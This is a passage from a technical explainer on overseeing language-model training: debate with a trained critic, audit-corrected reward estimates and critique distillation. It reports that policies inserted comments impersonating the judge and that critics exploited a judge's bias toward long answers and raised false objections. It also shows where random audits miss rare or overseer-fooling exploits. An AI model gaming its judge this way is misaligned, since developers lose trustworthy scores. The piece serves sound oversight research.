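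The same model played both debaters. It solved a problem as the generator, then attacked the solution as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, the generator earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

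The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with true answers, and kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining with further training. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

The policy trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Over the run, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

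The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests with no word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The team's blog post reports that accuracy collapsed in these tests. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. The team tolerates this behavior because developers would deploy only the generator's first answer.

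A rebuttal from the generator made no difference with the standard judge, and Elasky and colleagues found the same without training. The rebuttal helped when the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fifty words. In preliminary tests, critics with fixed weights gave little or no improvement over the judge alone, so training the critic seems to matter.

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a more worrying result. They also trained debaters on math problems with a weaker judge, and the generator became more accurate. But the critic learned to make false objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic would first call a solution correct, then attack it in the final turn. The policy Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems, so they limited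 its reasoning to 768 tokens, while the DeepMind policy had more to learn in both roles.

The policy's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because updates depend on differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than incorrect ones. If the critic drives both rates toward zero, the policy has little left to learn from.

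The DeepMind comparison used three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with true answers, all in mathematics. Debate also took longer to reach its peak because only about half of each batch trained the generator and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

Eight votes on each of the 1,024,000 rollouts in the earlier example would take about 8.2 million judge calls. At the prices Elasky and colleagues paid for a critique and one verdict, the run would cost about $22,000 with the larger Qwen pair or $780,000 with the Opus pair, not counting the other seven votes on each rollout.

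### Auditing a random sample

Human experts can't vote on every rollout, and the DeepMind team expects people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead. An audit can correct the average of cheap scores, whether they come from a live judge or a reward model:

corrected mean = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the reward model's score for a rollout and *y* is the overseer's. The first sum covers all *N* rollouts, and the second covers the *n* that the developer picked at random for the overseer to score. Suppose the reward model's scores average 74 over all 100,000 rollouts, but on the 400 that the overseer also scored, the reward model's scores average 73 and the overseer's average 65. The corrected mean is 74 + (65 − 73) = 66.

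The estimate is unbiased because the audited rollouts are a random sample. On average, the second term equals the overseer's mean minus the reward model's mean, so the reward model's mean cancels:

E[*f*] + (E[*y*] − E[*f*]) = E[*y*]

This holds no matter how biased the reward model is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves it for right-or-wrong verdicts and samples of any size.

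A poor reward model makes the estimate less precise instead. When *N* is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the audited differences, whose variance is

Var(*y* − *f*) = Var(*y*) + Var(*f*) − 2*ρ* √[Var(*y*) Var(*f*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both have variance *σ*² and the correlation is 0.8, this comes to 2*σ*² − 1.6*σ*² = 0.4*σ*². The correction has 40% of the variance of the overseer's scores, so a developer needs about 2.5 times fewer audits for the same precision. That means 400 instead of 1,000, which saves 300 hours at half an hour each. At a correlation of 0.5 the saving disappears, and below that the developer would do better to ignore the reward model.

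*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies *f* by a weight *λ* in both terms. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and a good choice of *λ* guarantees a variance no higher than that from the overseer's labels alone. In the example, the best weight is 0.8, which lowers the variance from 0.40*σ*² to 0.36*σ*².

How much the correction reduces auditing also depends on how often the overseer approves. Suppose the overseer and the reward model disagree on 8% of right-or-wrong verdicts, equally often in each direction, so the differences have a variance of 0.08. If the overseer accepts half the rollouts, its verdicts have a variance of 0.25, and the unweighted correction needs about two-thirds fewer audits than using the overseer alone. If the overseer accepts 95%, its verdicts have a variance of 0.0475, and the same correction needs about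 70% more audits. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly shows that whether a related correction beats human labels alone depends on the judge's accuracy and the true rate.

Small audits can still be useful. *PRECISE* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced variance with only 30 human labels. However, its best result had a standard error of 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way.

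The developer must not train the reward model on the audited rollouts before computing the estimate. A reward model fits the labels it was trained on, so *y* − *f* would come out too small. Afterward, the developer can use the same labels in the next refresh.

### What the corrected average leaves out

A falling corrected mean can reveal over-optimization, but it doesn't fix the scores used in training. Subtracting eight points from every rollout's score would leave the advantages unchanged.

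Developers can instead apply the correction to the update itself. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few samples from an accurate environment with many from a less accurate one that takes less compute. The resulting update is unbiased, and with the best weight it has lower variance than the accurate samples alone whenever samples from the two environments are correlated. But 5,000 audits spread over 1,000 updates would supply only five per update, so this correction would be very noisy.

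The problem is smaller when the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons, because each audit can influence the whole run. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the correction into DPO:

*L* = *L*ₐᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ *w* [*ℓ*(AI label) − *ℓ*(human label)]

*L*ₐᵢ is the average loss on pairs that an AI labeled, and *ℓ* is the loss on one of the *n* pairs that a person labeled too. A pair on which the AI and the person agree adds nothing to the correction. The weight *w* adjusts for human-labeled answers that came from a different policy, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweight old labels. On sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks, this correction worked better than mixing the human labels into the AI-labeled data, and it performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels.

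Random audits also usually miss severe errors that affect only one rollout in 10,000, for the same reason that samples used to measure advantage correlation do. *Metric Match* (2026) describes methods that audit the items expected to affect the estimate most, then reweight the results. Suppose the error is dangerous advice, and a filter that takes little compute flags 1% of rollouts, including all the dangerous ones. One flagged rollout in 100 would then be dangerous. Auditing 200 flagged rollouts would leave only a 13% chance of missing every case, but this helps only if the filter can detect the danger.

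Failures confined to one kind of question are also easy to overlook. Former-state capitals made up about 2% of the training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment. An audit of 400 questions would include about nine of them, and wrong verdicts on all nine would shift the average by only two points. Breaking the audit down by topic would expose the pattern, but only if former states were one of the topics.

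The corrected mean also includes the overseer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave high scores to the fake refusals, so audits by that judge would have wrongly indicated that training was going well.

### Training the policy on critiques

Critique distillation uses no reward model. The policy acts as its own teacher when a critique is in its input, and as the student when it isn't. Training minimizes

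*L* = Σ KL[ *π*(· | *x*, *s*ₜ) ‖ *π*(· | *x*, *c*, *s*ₜ) ]

where *x* is the prompt, *c* is the critique and *s*ₜ is the answer up to token *t*. KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. If the critique raises the probability of a sentence that states a missing assumption, training makes that sentence more likely even without the critique.

Jin, Li and colleagues used a critic with 3.8 billion parameters to train a policy with 14 billion in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (ICML 2026 workshop). The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, without solving the task or judging the answer. The policy's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. In a separate test, the untrained policy reached 72.1% when it could read a critique and revise its answer.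 Distillation seems to have kept about two-thirds of the gain from reading critiques, although the two tests used slightly different critics.

Results were weaker on science questions, which were tested with smaller models. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The test had only 121 questions, and picking the peak by test score makes the method look better than it is.

These experiments also relied on knowing which answers were correct. Bad critiques can make a policy worse, so Jin and colleagues kept only relevant critiques that led to a correct revision. In tasks that need expensive oversight, someone would have to judge the revisions, and that judgment would be expensive too.

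*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) omits that check. A language model assesses each answer against a rubric and turns its assessment into general advice, such as replacing vague praise in a travel guide with concrete details. The paper compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the same model scores each answer from 1 to 10 under the same rubric.

| Policy | Source of feedback | Held-out requests: scores → advice | WildBench: scores → advice |
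|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 79.2 → 80.0 | 18.4 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 80.4 → 80.7 | 19.2 → 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | 76.0 → 77.1 | 42.1 → 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 76.8 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 46.2 |

Advice improved performance on the training prompts less than scores did, but its gains carried over better to WildBench, a test of open-ended requests that the policies had not trained on. This suggests that advice led to less reward hacking. However, training lasted only about 88 updates (three passes through 7,500 prompts in batches of 256). Over-optimization in Ye and Benton's and Liu and colleagues' experiments often took hundreds of updates, so a longer run might have exposed new failures. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics and evaluated the policies.

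A policy trained on advice has no score to maximize, which removes one incentive to fool the overseer. But if the overseer misses a false claim, its advice won't discourage the claim.

The overseer's workload doesn't shrink either. With eight answers per prompt, each of these runs needed 180,000 assessments, which would take experts 90,000 hours at half an hour each. A developer with an expensive overseer would have to train a cheap model to write the critiques, and that model would be another learned copy of the overseer.

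### Whether to distill later or avoid it

Some researchers treat reliability and speed as separate problems. They would first look for any procedure that judges difficult outputs reliably, then distill it if it is too slow. A fast copy of an unreliable procedure has little value, and a reliable procedure can always generate training data. A 109-minute expert review also can't run inside a training loop, so for some overseers the only choices are a learned copy and a much weaker live judge.

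The opposing view is that distillation loses too much, especially on the hard cases that justified the expensive procedure. Lee, Phatale and colleagues' summaries suggest that people can notice the loss. A procedure may also behave differently once a policy trains against it. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to exploit the judge only during training, so tests on fixed answers would not have shown that it needed a word limit. Settling on a procedure before considering training is therefore risky.

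A reward model that performs well on average may be enough for summaries or travel guides, where a rare error is unlikely to do much harm. If one bad output could do serious harm, it makes more sense to run the full oversight procedure, perhaps even on the deployed system's outputs.

| Option | Recurring cost | Staleness | Openness to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | Very low | Grows until the next refresh | High, with no warning |
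| Live judge alone | One or more judge calls per rollout | No training set to outgrow, but its flaws stay fixed | High |
| Live judge and trained critic | Judge calls, a critique per rollout and more updates | The critic adapts to the policy | Lower in DeepMind's math experiment, but the critic may exploit the judge |
| Reward model and random audits | Overseer time for each check | Audits detect it but don't cure it | Common exploits show up; rare ones and those that fool the overseer don't |
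| Critique distillation | A critique per rollout | Low if each round uses new critiques | No score to maximize, but bad critiques still do harm |

Developers can combine these options. A live judge with a critic could score every rollout while an expert audits 400 of them every 100 updates. Over 1,000 updates, this would use 4,000 of the 5,000 labels in the earlier example. If the expert's and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 15 points and their correlation is 0.8, each corrected mean has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A drop of two points between checks would be unlikely to be noise. If the policy starts to exploit the judge and the correlation falls to 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.75. Developers should therefore save some labels for larger audits late in training.
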